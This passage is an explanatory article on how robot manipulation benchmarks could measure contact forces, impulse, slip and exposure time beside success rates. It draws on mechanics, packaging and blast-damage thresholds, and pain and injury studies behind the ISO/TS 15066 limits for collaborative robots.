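# Contact measures for robot manipulation benchmarks: peak and cumulative force, impulse, slip and exposure time

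## What a manipulation benchmark scores, and what happens at a contact

A robot manipulation benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as opening a drawer or moving a cup into a cupboard, on which researchers compare policies, the learned programs that control robot arms. Most benchmarks rank policies by how often they finish the task. Contact measures describe the forces between the robot, the object it holds and the things around it during those same attempts, how long the forces last, and whether the grip holds. They use quantities from mechanics and some limits from research on pain and injury.

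In a single attempt, called a trial, rollout or episode, a robot arm has to put a bottle on a shelf. It lifts the bottle, comes in too low, slams it against the edge of the shelf, then raises it a little and sets it down upright. The bottle is standing on the shelf before time runs out, so the trial counts as a success, just as it would if the bottle had never touched the edge. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a slammed bottle as an illustration and also replays recorded trials. In one of these, the contact force similarly jumps above its limit and falls back within a twentieth of a second, and the robot goes on to succeed.

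### How a trial becomes a score

Each task in a manipulation benchmark has a set of allowed starting positions, a goal condition that must be true at the end, and a time limit. In simulation, a program checks the goal condition against the simulator's record of where every object is. The success rate is the share of trials that meet the goal condition in time.

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) prints the whole file for one such task, "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". The bowl's starting position is somewhere in a 5-centimetre square on a kitchen table. The plate's is in another square of that size, 25 centimetres away, and the cabinet's is in a 2-centimetre square on the other side. The goal condition has two clauses, that the top drawer is open and that the bowl is in it. Other tasks use clauses such as "on" (one object rests on another) or "turned off".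 The simulation stops as soon as every clause holds.

The goal condition is a function $g(s)$ that takes the state $s$ of the simulated world and returns 1 or 0. Its clauses depend only on where objects are at one moment, not on how they got there. The plate appears in neither clause, so the robot can shove it off the table on the way to the drawer and still succeed. It can also yank the drawer against its stop or let go of the bowl too high. The simulation ends as soon as both clauses hold, so it doesn't show what happens to the bowl afterwards.

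Reporting contact quantities beside the success rate keeps years of published scores comparable. A designer could instead write a force limit into the goal condition. LIBERO-Safety, a 2026 benchmark with new tasks, counts safety towards success, but as Fan and colleagues point out, its success rate then measures something different from the original benchmark's.

### LIBERO and RoboCasa-365

Much of the evidence on contact in scored trials comes from two simulated benchmarks. Both run on robosuite, a robot manipulation simulator that uses the MuJoCo physics engine to compute motion and contact forces.

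LIBERO has 130 tasks, most of which involve moving household objects around a table or kitchen counter. Liu and colleagues built it to study lifelong learning, or whether a robot that learns tasks one after another can still do the earlier ones. They gave each policy 20 test trials per task, of at most 600 steps each. Three suites of 10 tasks each vary one thing: the objects' positions, the objects themselves, or the goal. The remaining 100 tasks mix all three kinds of variation, and 10 of them are long and multi-stage. Later work mostly skips the lifelong-learning test and runs the three small suites plus the 10 long tasks. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting policies to new tasks, does this with 50 trials per task.

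Success rates on LIBERO are nearly saturated. Of the 18 policies that Fan and colleagues ran, 15 succeeded in more than 90% of trials. The best four succeeded in 97.6% to 97.9% of trials, a difference of two trials in 800.

RoboCasa-365 is harder. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) expanded an earlier kitchen simulator, *RoboCasa* (2024), from 100 tasks to 365. In 65 of them, called "atomic" tasks, the robot, an arm on a wheeled base, performs one skill. The other 300 string several skills together. Each task has its own time limit and a yes-or-no goal condition about an end state, such as whether the fridge door is closed, the dishwasher rack is fully in, or the item is in the cabinet. The contact studies mostly use 18 of the atomic tasks. On these, the best model in *RoboCasa365* averaged 68.5% success, and the best policy in later runs by Fan and colleagues reached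 81.9%.

Nasiriany and colleagues looked at how contacts went wrong, but only on multi-skill tasks where their model succeeded in 30% of trials or fewer. They describe the robot dropping a bowl just short of the microwave, accidentally pushing in an oven rack, and failing to press a toaster lever all the way. A similar drop or knock in a successful trial does not affect the score.

### Policies, control steps and physics steps

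Most of the policies in these comparisons are vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA model is built on a large pretrained model and turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. On RoboCasa-365, the inputs are three 256-by-256-pixel images, the instruction, and the robot's own position and gripper state. The output is a list of 12 numbers, seven for the hand and gripper and five for the wheeled base and torso.

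Neither those inputs nor the policy's outputs include a force. The hand commands specify a change of position, which a lower-level controller converts into joint torques. The controller behaves roughly like a spring between the hand's actual position and its commanded position. If the commanded position lies inside the shelf, the hand stops at the wood and pushes harder the farther it is from that position. So a policy can press very hard without ever issuing a command to press hard. Training does little to discourage this. The policies learn mainly by imitating human demonstrations, and Fan and colleagues observe that the training goal is to reduce error in the actions or the end point, with no term for contact force.

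On both benchmarks, the policy's commands take effect 20 times a second, so the interval between commands, called a control step, is 50 milliseconds. The simulator has to advance in much shorter intervals, called physics steps, because bodies that jumped ahead 50 milliseconds at a time would end up inside one another. MuJoCo's default physics step is 2 milliseconds, which gives 25 physics steps per control step. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 25 millimetres in a control step and 1 millimetre in a physics step.

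A hard bottle striking hard wood may be in contact for only a few milliseconds. The impact then ends before the next command arrives, and a log that records the force once per control step can miss the peak. Fan and colleagues warn that MuJoCo smooths brief impacts, so the size of a short simulated peak depends partly on the physics engine.

### Forces at a contact

Where two bodies touch, each pushes on the other with an equal and opposite force. It helps to split that force in two. The normal force $F_n$ acts at right angles to the surfaces and presses them together. The tangential force $F_t$ acts along the surfaces, and friction supplies it. Friction has a ceiling, which in the standard (Coulomb) approximation is

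$$|F_t| \le \mu F_n,$$

where $\mu$, the coefficient of friction, depends on the two materials. Below the ceiling the surfaces stick. If holding them still would take a larger tangential force than $\mu F_n$, they slide.

Friction determines whether a gripper keeps hold of a bottle. If two fingers squeeze a half-kilogram bottle from the sides and the friction coefficient $\mu$ is 0.5, each finger supports half of the bottle's 4.9-newton weight and must press with at least 4.9 newtons. If the arm accelerates upwards at 5 metres per second squared, the load rises to 7.4 newtons, and each finger must press with at least that much force. A knock against the shelf adds to the load for a few milliseconds, and the bottle can then slide or twist in the grip even if the fingers never open. Squeezing harder helps hold a glass bottle but would crush a paper cup, so grip force has a lower bound set by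 friction and an upper bound set by the object.

Contact is therefore not a fault in itself. A robot cannot close a fridge without pushing on the door, and two of the RoboCasa-365 tasks consist of pressing down a kettle lever and pressing a microwave's start button. Another task asks the robot to clean a cutting board by scrubbing it or pressing on it, but its description gives no figure for the force. The contacts worth worrying about are those the task did not require, such as a forearm against a cabinet frame or the bottle against the shelf edge, and required contacts that the robot made with far too much force.

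A simple flag for "the arm touched the furniture" cannot tell these apart. Fan and colleagues kept such a flag out of their safety score because in crowded kitchens it goes up almost regardless of how the robot behaves. They attach tags to each task instead, and the tags switch off any limit that the task itself requires the robot to break. For opening a drawer, the limit on force between arm and furniture goes, while a ceiling on the largest force at any contact stays. (By this scoring, 38 to 56% of each policy's successes on RoboCasa-365 still broke at least one limit.)

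An exemption set by a tag lasts for the whole trial, even if only part of the task needs it. One LIBERO task has the robot turn on a stove and then put a moka pot on it. The knob has to move, so the check for disturbed objects is off, and it stays off while the robot carries the pot past everything else on the table. This is a deliberate choice to miss some violations in exchange for fewer false ones. It seems reasonable for a first version, but some trials include both needed and unneeded contact, and the tags can't separate the two.

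In their survey of safety in robot manipulation, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that many irreversible failures happen during contact. A motion that is correct in theory can still jam a part during insertion or overload a grasp if force is badly controlled, even briefly. They also consider capability benchmarks insufficient for judging whether a robot carried out a task safely.

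### An early case for more than pass or fail

Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025), in *RoboEval*, tested whether measures of behaviour add information to the success rate. They built eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, including lifting a tray, packing a box and turning a valve, each in several variations. Besides success, they logged how far the arms travelled, how well the two arms moved together, and the jerk of the motion (the rate at which acceleration changes). They also counted self-collisions, collisions with the surroundings, and slips.

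The first version of the study compared four policies: two widely used imitation learners (ACT and Diffusion Policy), a plain behavioural-cloning network, and OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. When the tray's starting angle varied, the policies lifted it in 63 to 76% of trials, with no statistically significant difference between them. However, ACT and Diffusion Policy moved the hands with less jerk than the other two, and ACT let the tray slip least often.

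On the easiest version of the valve task, success rates barely separated the policies. ACT and the behavioural-cloning network succeeded in every trial, and Diffusion Policy succeeded in 97%. The behavioural measures still showed differences between the three, but it is less clear which policy did best on them. It was ACT according to the paper's text, but Diffusion Policy according to the chart's caption.

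In a revised version with newer policies, the policy with the highest success rate also came first in only 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures across the eight tasks. In the box-packing task, the VLA model π0.5 succeeded in 54% of trials and ACT in 48%, but ACT's motion had a quarter of the jerk and its path was 2.7 times shorter.

Wang and colleagues also found a statistically significant correlation between the measures and success in 59.4% of task-measure pairs. They take this as a sign that the measures capture something relevant to skill. But a measure that tracked success perfectly would be redundant, and the tray task is more useful to anyone interested in contact, because slips differed there even though success was level. The direction of the correlation also changed from task to task, so no single behavioural measure could replace the others.

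The study gives only partial evidence about contact. Jerk describes motion, and an arm can move smoothly while pressing on a table with its full strength. The collision counts don't record force, so a light touch and a hard impact count the same. The study counts a slip only when a held object loses contact with the gripper, so it misses a bottle that slides three centimetres through the fingers but stays between them.

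For the bottle on the shelf, a log of this sort would count a collision and perhaps a slip. It would not show how hard the bottle hit the shelf, how much force the two took over the whole trial, or how long the force stayed near or above a harmful level. It also would not show whether the bottle shifted in the grip, or whether the robot backed off after the blow or kept pushing.

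## Peak force, impulse, cumulative force and exposure time in mechanics

A sensor that continuously recorded the force between the bottle and the shelf would produce a curve of newtons against seconds. Peak force is the highest point of that curve, cumulative force is the area under it, and exposure time is how long it stays above a chosen limit. Impulse is also an area, but forces in opposite directions subtract. Two contacts with the same impulse can have peak forces that differ tenfold.

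### Formulas and units

Write $\mathbf{F}_c(t)$ for the force vector at contact $c$ at time $t$, in a trial that lasts $T$ seconds. The peak force, in newtons, is

$$F_{\text{peak}} = \max_{0\le t\le T}\ \max_{c}\ |\mathbf{F}_c(t)|.$$

A force value means little unless the benchmark states which contacts it covers. At each recorded step, Fan and colleagues take the largest force between any two touching bodies, excluding static contacts already present in the starting scene. They do not add forces from different pairs, so two fingers that press with 20 newtons each count as 20 newtons, not 40. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) instead integrate pressure as a vector over the whole contact surface and take the magnitude of the result. This works for a palm against a flat surface, but a hand squeezing a thin rod hard could still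 have a resultant near zero.

The impulse of a contact keeps the direction of the force:

$$\mathbf{J}_c = \int_0^T \mathbf{F}_c(t)\,dt.$$

Impulse is measured in newton-seconds, which are equivalent to kilogram-metres per second, the unit of momentum. The impulses of all the forces on a body, including gravity and any motors, add up to its change in momentum.

Cumulative force discards direction before integrating:

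$$C = \sum_c \int_0^T |\mathbf{F}_c(t)|\,dt.$$

This is also in newton-seconds, so the unit alone does not tell a reader which of the two a benchmark has computed. A variant counts only the force above a limit $L$:

$$E_L = \sum_c \int_0^T \max\big(|\mathbf{F}_c(t)| - L,\ 0\big)\,dt.$$

Exposure time is the number of seconds for which the safety margin $\rho(t) = L - \max_c|\mathbf{F}_c(t)|$ is below a stated value $\rho_0$. Setting $\rho_0$ to zero gives the time above the limit, and a positive $\rho_0$ also counts near misses. Fan and colleagues report the share of control steps in a trial that have a negative margin. Pagliarani and colleagues scale the margin by the limit, as $1 - F/F_{\max}$, so a 50-newton contact under a 200-newton limit has a margin of 0.75 instead of 150 newtons. Scaled margins for force, pressure and acceleration can be plotted on one axis, although a margin of 0.75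 need not mean the same distance from harm for each.

### Forces that cancel and sums that grow

Two fingers squeeze a paper cup from opposite sides with 20 newtons each for 5 seconds. One finger's impulse on the cup is 100 newton-seconds to the right and the other's is 100 newton-seconds to the left, so the total is zero, as expected for a cup that hasn't moved. The cumulative force is 200 newton-seconds. Impulse can't be used to detect a crushing grip, because a gripper can flatten the cup while the vector impulse on it stays at zero.

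Opposing forces also cancel when summed over time. If a hand knocks the left wall of a cupboard and then the right wall, with an impulse of 1 newton-second each time, the total vector impulse is zero and the cumulative force is 2 newton-seconds. A benchmark that reports impulse should therefore report it for each contact separately.

Software usually replaces the integral with a sum over recorded steps. If the force at step $i$ is $F_i$ and the steps are $\Delta t$ seconds apart, then

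$$C \approx \Delta t \sum_i |F_i|.$$

Some benchmarks leave out the factor $\Delta t$ and report the sum of the force samples in newtons. A steady 30-newton press lasting 10 seconds then scores 6,000 newtons at 20 samples a second, 12,000 at 40, and 150,000 at 500. Including $\Delta t$ gives 300 newton-seconds at all three rates.

*ManiSkill-HAB* (2024), a benchmark of home-rearrangement tasks, limits the robot's cumulative force to 10,000 newtons when it opens or closes furniture. *EVE* (2025), a paper on a system that generates and checks robot actions, also defines the benchmark's cumulative collision measure as a sum over time in newtons. How much contact this limit allows depends on the sampling rate. At 20 samples a second, the limit is equivalent to 500 newton-seconds, and a 30-newton press reaches it in about 17 seconds, while at 500 samples a second the same press reaches it in two-thirds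 of a second. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) uses separate symbols for current and accumulated collision force, which helps readers avoid comparing a total with a peak.

### One impact on a soft and a hard surface

A 1-kilogram object travels at 0.5 metres per second into a surface that cannot move, and bounces straight back at the same speed. The contact behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, work through this model for a robot striking a person, and the calculation carries over to objects. At the moment of greatest compression the object has stopped, so all its kinetic energy is in the spring:

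$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \frac{F_{\text{peak}}^2}{2k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F_{\text{peak}} = v\sqrt{km}.$$

With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the surface compresses by 5 millimetres and the peak force is 50 newtons. With a stiffness of 1,000,000 newtons per metre, it compresses by 0.5 millimetres and the peak force is 500 newtons. The surface stores 0.125 joules in both cases.

The force rises and falls as half a sine wave, and the contact lasts $\pi\sqrt{m/k}$, about 31 milliseconds on the soft surface and 3.1 milliseconds on the hard one. The object arrives and rebounds at 0.5 metres per second, so its velocity changes by 1 metre per second and the impulse is 1.0 newton-second on both surfaces. Making the surface a hundred times stiffer makes the force curve ten times taller and ten times narrower, so the area under it, which is the impulse, stays the same.

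Rebound, by contrast, changes the impulse but not the peak force. Zanella and colleagues point out that the load peaks at greatest compression, before any rebound. If the object stuck to the surface instead of bouncing, the peak would still be 50 or 500 newtons, but the impulse would be 0.5.

If the struck object can recoil, the mass in the formula becomes the reduced mass $\mu = m_1m_2/(m_1+m_2)$ of the two bodies. Hitting a second 1-kilogram object that is free to slide would give peak forces of 35 and 354 newtons. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) quotes the same relation from ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots that work beside people. The specification uses it to convert a force limit into a speed limit.

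Real robot contacts depart from this picture in at least two ways. In the impact experiments of *On Inverse Inertia Matrix and Contact-Force Model for Robotic Manipulators* (2021), the force did not peak at the moment of greatest compression, which rules out a pure spring. Models that add damping fitted better. A robot arm also has motors that go on pushing during the impact. *Soft yet Effective Robots via Holistic Co-Design* (2025) gives an upper bound on the peak that includes this push. For a single contact spring and a constant push $f$ it reduces to

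$$F_{\text{peak}} \le f + \sqrt{f^2 + kmv^2}.$$

A 30-newton push raises the bound to 88 newtons on the soft surface and 531 newtons on the hard one, so the push matters far more where the contact is soft. The push also lengthens the contact and adds to the impulse until the robot backs off. For this reason, *Reacting to Contact* (2022) uses the impulse of a collision to measure how good a robot's collision reflex is.

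### Three contacts and three rankings

The table compares the two impacts with a steady press of 30 newtons for 10 seconds, first under a limit of 40 newtons and then under one of 20. Both limits are only illustrative.

| Quantity | Soft impact | Hard impact | Steady press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak force | 50 N | 500 N | 30 N |
| Contact duration | 31 ms | 3.1 ms | 10 s |
| Impulse at the contact | 1.0 N·s | 1.0 N·s | 300 N·s |
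| Cumulative force | 1.0 N·s | 1.0 N·s | 300 N·s |
| Time above 40 N | 13 ms | 3.0 ms | 0 |
| Integral of force above 40 N | 0.09 N·s | 0.88 N·s | 0 |
| Time above 20 N | 23 ms | 3.1 ms | 10 s |

The hard impact has the highest peak force and the press has the lowest. The two impacts have the same cumulative force, and the press has 300 times as much. The soft impact spends the most time above 40 newtons because its force curve is wider near the top. If the limit is lowered to 20 newtons, the press goes from the shortest exposure time to the longest, so an exposure time is hard to interpret without its limit.

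During the press, the surface gives the hand the 300 newton-seconds shown in the impulse row, but nothing moves because the arm's motors supply an equal impulse in the opposite direction. A contact impulse equals the change in momentum only when no other force acts, which is nearly true for a 3-millisecond blow but far from true for a 10-second press.

### The same contacts in a 20-hertz log

A log with one entry per 50-millisecond control step can store either an average or an instantaneous reading. If it stores the average and each impact falls within a single step, it records both impacts as 20 newtons (1.0 newton-second divided by 0.05 seconds) and the steady press as 30 newtons. The gentle press then appears more forceful than a 500-newton blow.

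An instantaneous reading every 50 milliseconds would catch the soft impact about 63% of the time and the hard one about 6%. A reading taken during contact can fall anywhere on the half sine wave, and on average it shows 64% of the true peak. Over very many repeats, counting the misses as zeros, the readings average 20 newtons for both impacts, so their sum multiplied by the step length is a fair estimate of cumulative force for a large batch of trials. The estimate is unreliable for a single trial, because most logs of the hard impact would contain no force and the rest would mostly show a few hundred newtons. Exposure time is also unreliable, since one reading above the limit counts as 50 milliseconds even though the hard contact lasted only three.

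Sampling every 2 milliseconds, a common physics step, helps a great deal. For the soft impact, the largest reading is within 1% of the peak. For the hard one it can still be anywhere between 270 and 500 newtons, depending on where the samples happen to fall, and guaranteeing an error under 5% takes a reading about every 0.6 milliseconds. (These figures assume that the simulator computes the force itself correctly, which is a separate problem.)

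Packaging engineers have dealt with the same difficulty for decades. ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Mechanical-Shock Fragility of Products, Using Shock Machines* (1999) specifies the frequency range of the instruments and has laboratories smooth the recorded pulse before reading its peak. It also has them calculate the velocity change by integrating the recorded curve, rather than by assuming a simple geometric pulse. That assumption can cause large errors. In the repeated tests of water striking a wall reported in *Experimental investigation of dynamic pressure loads during dam break* (2013), treating each pressure pulse as a triangle underestimated the impulse by about a quarter. The study also describes impulse as more consistent than peak pressure, which fits the worked example, where a hundredfold change in stiffness did not change the impulse. Impulse is easier to reproduce, but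 it does not indicate how hard the surface was.

### When a blow is short

Whether peak force or impulse predicts damage depends on how quickly the struck object responds. Nesterenko, in *Shock (Blast) Mitigation by "Soft" Condensed Matter*, treats a structure as a mass on a spring with a natural period of vibration. If the load lasts much less than one period, the maximum deflection depends only on the impulse, whatever the shape of the pulse. If the load arrives suddenly and stays, the maximum deflection depends on the peak force, not on the impulse, and is twice what the same force would cause if applied slowly.

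A shelf that vibrates at 20 hertz has a period of 50 milliseconds, much longer than the 3.1-millisecond blow, so it bends about as far as it would under a steady load of 126 newtons, a quarter of the peak. A glass that rings at 2,000 hertz has a period of half a millisecond, much shorter than the blow, so the full 500 newtons matter. In a single contact, impulse can therefore determine how one body responds while peak force determines how the other does.

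An ASTM test uses this distinction to set two thresholds for each product, and a shock causes damage only if it exceeds both. The critical velocity change is the impulse per unit mass below which no shock damages the product, however high its peak force. Laboratories find it by applying pulses of at most 3 milliseconds, or shorter if a component has a natural frequency above 56 hertz, and raising the velocity change in steps until something breaks. The critical acceleration is the peak force per unit mass above which the product fails, once the velocity change is well above its own threshold.

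In the worked example, the 1-kilogram object changes velocity by 1 metre per second on either surface, but its peak acceleration is about 5 g on the soft surface and 51 g on the hard one. A product with thresholds of 0.6 metres per second for velocity change and 20 g for acceleration would survive the soft impact and break in the hard one. A product with a critical velocity change of 1.2 metres per second would survive both, so peak force alone would wrongly predict damage on the hard surface. These thresholds are imprecise, however. When laboratories repeated the velocity test on three types of product, the standard deviation within a laboratory ranged from 0.17 to 0.55 metres per second, which is large relative to a threshold of 0.6.

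Blast engineers draw the boundary as a curve. *A Deep Surrogate Model for Robust and Generalizable Long-Term Blast Wave Prediction* (2026) uses a hyperbola for minor damage to a building:

$$(\Delta p - 6.205)(I - 0.517) = 3.185,$$

with peak overpressure $\Delta p$ in kilopascals and impulse $I$ in kilopascal-seconds. A pressure below 6.2 never reaches the curve, however long it lasts, and an impulse below 0.517 never reaches it, however sharp the peak. Between those extremes the two trade off. At 10 kilopascals the threshold impulse is about 1.36, and at 20 it is about 0.75. The constants have nothing to do with kitchens, but the shape of the curve is the same as in the packaging test.

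### Kinds of damage

Brittle materials such as glass and ceramics crack when the stress at a flaw gets too high, even for a moment, so peak force is the natural measure for a stiff, fast-responding object. Contact area can matter more than force, though. A 500-newton push spread over 50 square centimetres produces a pressure of 0.1 megapascals, while a 50-newton knock on a corner of 1 square millimetre produces 50 megapascals, 500 times as much. A benchmark that logs peak force but not area would wrongly rank the push as more dangerous to a glass.

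**Crushing and denting.** *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety et al., 2026), a benchmark that tracks damage to household objects, notes that a paper cup deforms more easily when squeezed than when briefly knocked. The peak force at each finger shows whether the cup's wall will buckle, and the distance the fingers then travel determines how flat the cup ends up. Force times distance is energy, so energy predicts permanent deformation better than peak force does. Hardness is load divided by the area of the dent, so the dent's volume is roughly the absorbed energy divided by the hardness. The 0.125 joules in the worked example would leave a dent of about 0.25 cubic millimetres in a metal with a hardness of 500 megapascals, if all the energy went into the dent.

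The relevant energy is the part of the robot's kinetic energy that the contact absorbs. A 20-kilogram robot moving at 0.5 metres per second has 2.5 joules of kinetic energy. If it hits a free 1-kilogram object, only 0.12 joules compress the contact, but if the object is pinned against a wall, the contact absorbs nearly all 2.5 joules.

**Wear.** Rubbing removes material in proportion to the normal force times the sliding distance, divided by the hardness of the softer surface. Cumulative force is therefore a fair proxy for wear only if the sliding speed is constant. Scrubbing a board with 30 newtons for 10 seconds gives 300 newton-seconds at any speed, but scrubbing at 0.2 metres per second covers two metres and causes twice as much wear as scrubbing at 0.1 metres per second, which covers one. Pressing without sliding causes almost no wear.

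**Fatigue.** Repeated loads can break a part that would survive any one of them. Engineers usually model the damage per cycle as a power of the load. With an exponent of 3, one 500-newton blow does as much fatigue damage as a thousand 50-newton blows, although the thousand have a hundred times the cumulative force. A plain sum of force therefore gives hard blows far too little weight. Counting blows can also mislead, because one blow can cause several load cycles. *On the risk of fatigue failure of structural elements* (2023), a study of structures slammed by waves, points out that a structure left ringing by a short blow goes through a series of decaying load cycles. By its formula, with 2% damping and an exponent of 3, the series does about 3.2 times the damage of its first cycle. A slower load that causes no ringing produces only one cycle.

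**Heating.** When a plastic lid rests against a hot stove, force hardly matters, so the useful measure is exposure time above a temperature limit rather than a force limit. Friction heat, however, grows with force, sliding speed and duration. The scrubbing example, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, produces 1.5 watts of friction heat, or 15 joules in total.

Since Housner's work on earthquakes in 1963, engineers have calculated the smallest ground acceleration that overturns a free-standing block for a given pulse shape, and *Rocking of rigid blocks* (2021) derives exact criteria in terms of energy. The same mechanics applies to a bottle. A uniform half-kilogram bottle, 20 centimetres tall and 7 wide, begins to tip under a steady push of 0.86 newtons at its top. A push of half a newton does not topple it, even when held for an hour, which adds up to 1,800 newton-seconds. A quick knock at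 the top topples it if the impulse reaches about 0.1 newton-seconds, whether the peak force is 5 newtons or 500, provided the base doesn't slide. That impulse supplies the 0.03 joules needed to lift the bottle's centre of mass over the edge of its base. A force limit low enough to prevent toppling would forbid nearly every useful contact, so it is better for a benchmark to check directly whether the bottle fell.

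### How much a single number loses

None of these quantities can replace the others for every contact, whatever data on robots show. But a benchmark contains only some of the possible contacts. For elastic rebounds from a fixed surface, peak force equals half the impulse times $\sqrt{k/m}$. If all the impacts in a benchmark involved similar masses and similar surfaces, peak force and impulse would rank them identically, and reporting both would be redundant.

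In a trial extension of their scoring, Fan and colleagues added a limit on the largest contact torque, the twisting load at a contact, to 600 recorded LIBERO trials. The torque margin correlated strongly with the peak-force margin, at 0.85 to 0.89, but most of the trials that the torque limit flagged had passed the existing limits. Limits on two closely related contact quantities can therefore flag different trials, at least with those thresholds. How often policies strike hard surfaces, lean on soft ones or squeeze too long depends on the policies and the tasks, so it cannot be predicted from mechanics and can only be measured by scoring trials.

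## Experiments on pain and injury, and the force limits built on them

Many of the force limits in robot benchmarks come from safety rules for factories where robots and people share a workspace. The committees that wrote those rules used experiments in which volunteers said when a push or a blow began to hurt. Researchers who study cuts and damaged tendons use animal tissue instead. Some benchmarks now apply the safety limits to a robot's contact with objects such as bottles and shelves.

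### Volunteers and the onset of pain

Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, tested 112 working-age volunteers at 28 places on the body. They ruled out cadaver and animal data because such tests often use lethal loads.

For slow pressing, an experimenter turned a crank that drove a rod into the skin at 1 millimetre per second. When the volunteer felt slight pain, they pressed a switch and the rod sprang back. For impacts, a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms struck the same spot repeatedly, 0.05 metres per second faster each time, until the volunteer said stop. Sleep masks and headphones kept people from tensing before a blow. The team recorded peak force for the blunt impactor, a foam disc 30 millimetres across, and peak pressure for the semi-sharp one, a 14-millimetre square aluminium block with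 rounded edges.

The limits they proposed differ greatly across the body:

| Place | Slow press, disc | Impact, disc | Slow press, block | Impact, block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 40 N | 70 N | 40 N/cm² | 50 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 60 N | 90 N | 50 N/cm² | 60 N/cm² |
| Lower back | 110 N | 180 N | 60 N/cm² | 200 N/cm² |
| Back of the hand | 150 N | 250 N | 170 N/cm² | 470 N/cm² |
| Forefinger pad | 150 N | 390 N | 70 N/cm² | 240 N/cm² |

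These are not forces below which nobody feels pain. Each one is the load at which three-quarters of a workforce, 70% of it male, would report pain. Behrens and colleagues fitted a curve for the share of people who already feel pain at a force $F$:

$$P(F) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\dfrac{\ln F - b}{a}\right)}.$$

For a slow press on the back of the hand, $b$ is 4.67 and $a$ is 0.28. With these values, a quarter of people feel pain by 78 newtons, half by 107 and three-quarters by 145, which is rounded up to 150 in the table. None of the volunteers was injured, even slightly. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the load at which pain begins.

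Other experiments found similar results for force. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports on 40 men tested at 29 body parts. Depending on the body part, pain began at 24 to 107 newtons on average and became unbearable at 90 to 430 newtons.

Pressure results agree less well. Park, Han and colleagues tested 90 Korean men at 15 body sites in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (2019). The men's thresholds were on average about 20% higher than those of an 11-person control group that Behrens and colleagues tested with the same kind of block. An earlier study of 100 people, which supplied the pressure limits in the specification that most robot makers follow, gave far higher values. Its figure for the abdomen was 335 newtons per square centimetre, against 49 in the control group. Behrens and colleagues doubt the larger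 figure because the same study reported a force of only 36 newtons at the abdomen.

### ISO/TS 15066 and ISO 10218-2

ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, permits contact between robots and people if force and pressure stay below limits for each body region. Its pressure limits apply to a semi-sharp part that clamps the body. According to Behrens and colleagues, its force limits for blunt contact are estimates from older literature, and the committee regarded them as preliminary.

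The specification distinguishes transient from quasi-static contact. In transient contact, the robot briefly strikes a body part that can recoil. In quasi-static contact, it traps the body part and keeps pressing. The transient force limit is twice the quasi-static one. In *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper on how people interpret the specification, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) quote transient limits of 280 newtons for the hand and 420 for the back. The corresponding quasi-static limits are therefore 140 and 210 newtons.

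The hand limits are close to what Behrens and colleagues measured on the back of the hand, 150 newtons for pressing and 250 for impact. At the lower back, they measured 110 and 180 newtons, about half of what the specification allows. A factor of two between impact and pressing is close to the average ratio measured with blunt surfaces, 1.8, but that ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body. With the semi-sharp block, the ratio averaged 2.8.

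ISO 10218-2, the current standard for industrial robot installations, dates from 2025. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes its final draft, which calls a trapped body part "constrained" and one that can move away "unconstrained". The draft treats the first half second of any contact as transient and the rest as quasi-static. Besides force and pressure, it limits the robot's kinetic energy to 0.11 joules for the face, 0.49 for the hand and 1.6 for the chest. If the hand acts as a spring with the specification's stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, 0.49 joules produces a peak force of 271 newtons, so the energy and force limits for the hand are nearly equivalent.

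### One trapped hand, two speed limits

Suppose a robot pins a worker's hand to a table, detects the contact and backs away after a tenth of a second. ISO/TS 15066 first defines quasi-static contact by whether the body part is trapped, so the limit would be 140 newtons. It later adds that the force must last for an extended time, which this force didn't. A white paper from the TÜV Austria Group, a safety-testing company, treats contact as transient if it lasts at most half a second and the person can then withdraw, so by its definition the limit is 280 newtons.

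The reading also affects the safe speed, which assessors calculate from the force limit using the specification's reduced-mass impact formula. If an assessor enters a mass of 0.6 kilograms for a free hand, the formula allows a UR10e, a common industrial arm, to move at about 1.25 metres per second. If the assessor treats the trapped hand as immovable, the allowed speed drops to 0.28 metres per second with the same 280-newton limit.

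Kirschner and colleagues checked the calculation with four commercial robots and a spring-loaded force gauge. They skipped the hand tests at the higher speeds because they expected forces above the gauge's 500-newton maximum. At the lower speeds, one robot, a Techman TM5, hit with 427 newtons when the contact point was close to its base and 292 newtons when it was farther out. The formula uses one mass for the whole robot, but the effective mass at the robot's hand depends on the arm's posture. The team recommends measuring the force directly. They estimate that this takes about five hours for three contact points and two body parts, and a factory has to repeat it whenever the installation changes.

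### Edges, corners and pig tissue

The limits for blunt contact don't cover a robot that carries a knife or an opened tin. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on such contacts, in which a weighted pendulum swung into pigs' feet. The feet hung on a second pendulum that could swing back like a person's arm, and the small rear claws stood in for fingers. The impactors were a right-angled wedge, a sharp corner (an "edge" in the study) and a metal sheet 1.5 millimetres thick. Of 720 impacts at up to 2 metres per second, 333 cut the skin and 19 damaged tendon or bone. Below half a metre per second, the wedge and the sheet caused no cuts, but the corner cut the skin in 17% of impacts with the heavier of two arm masses.

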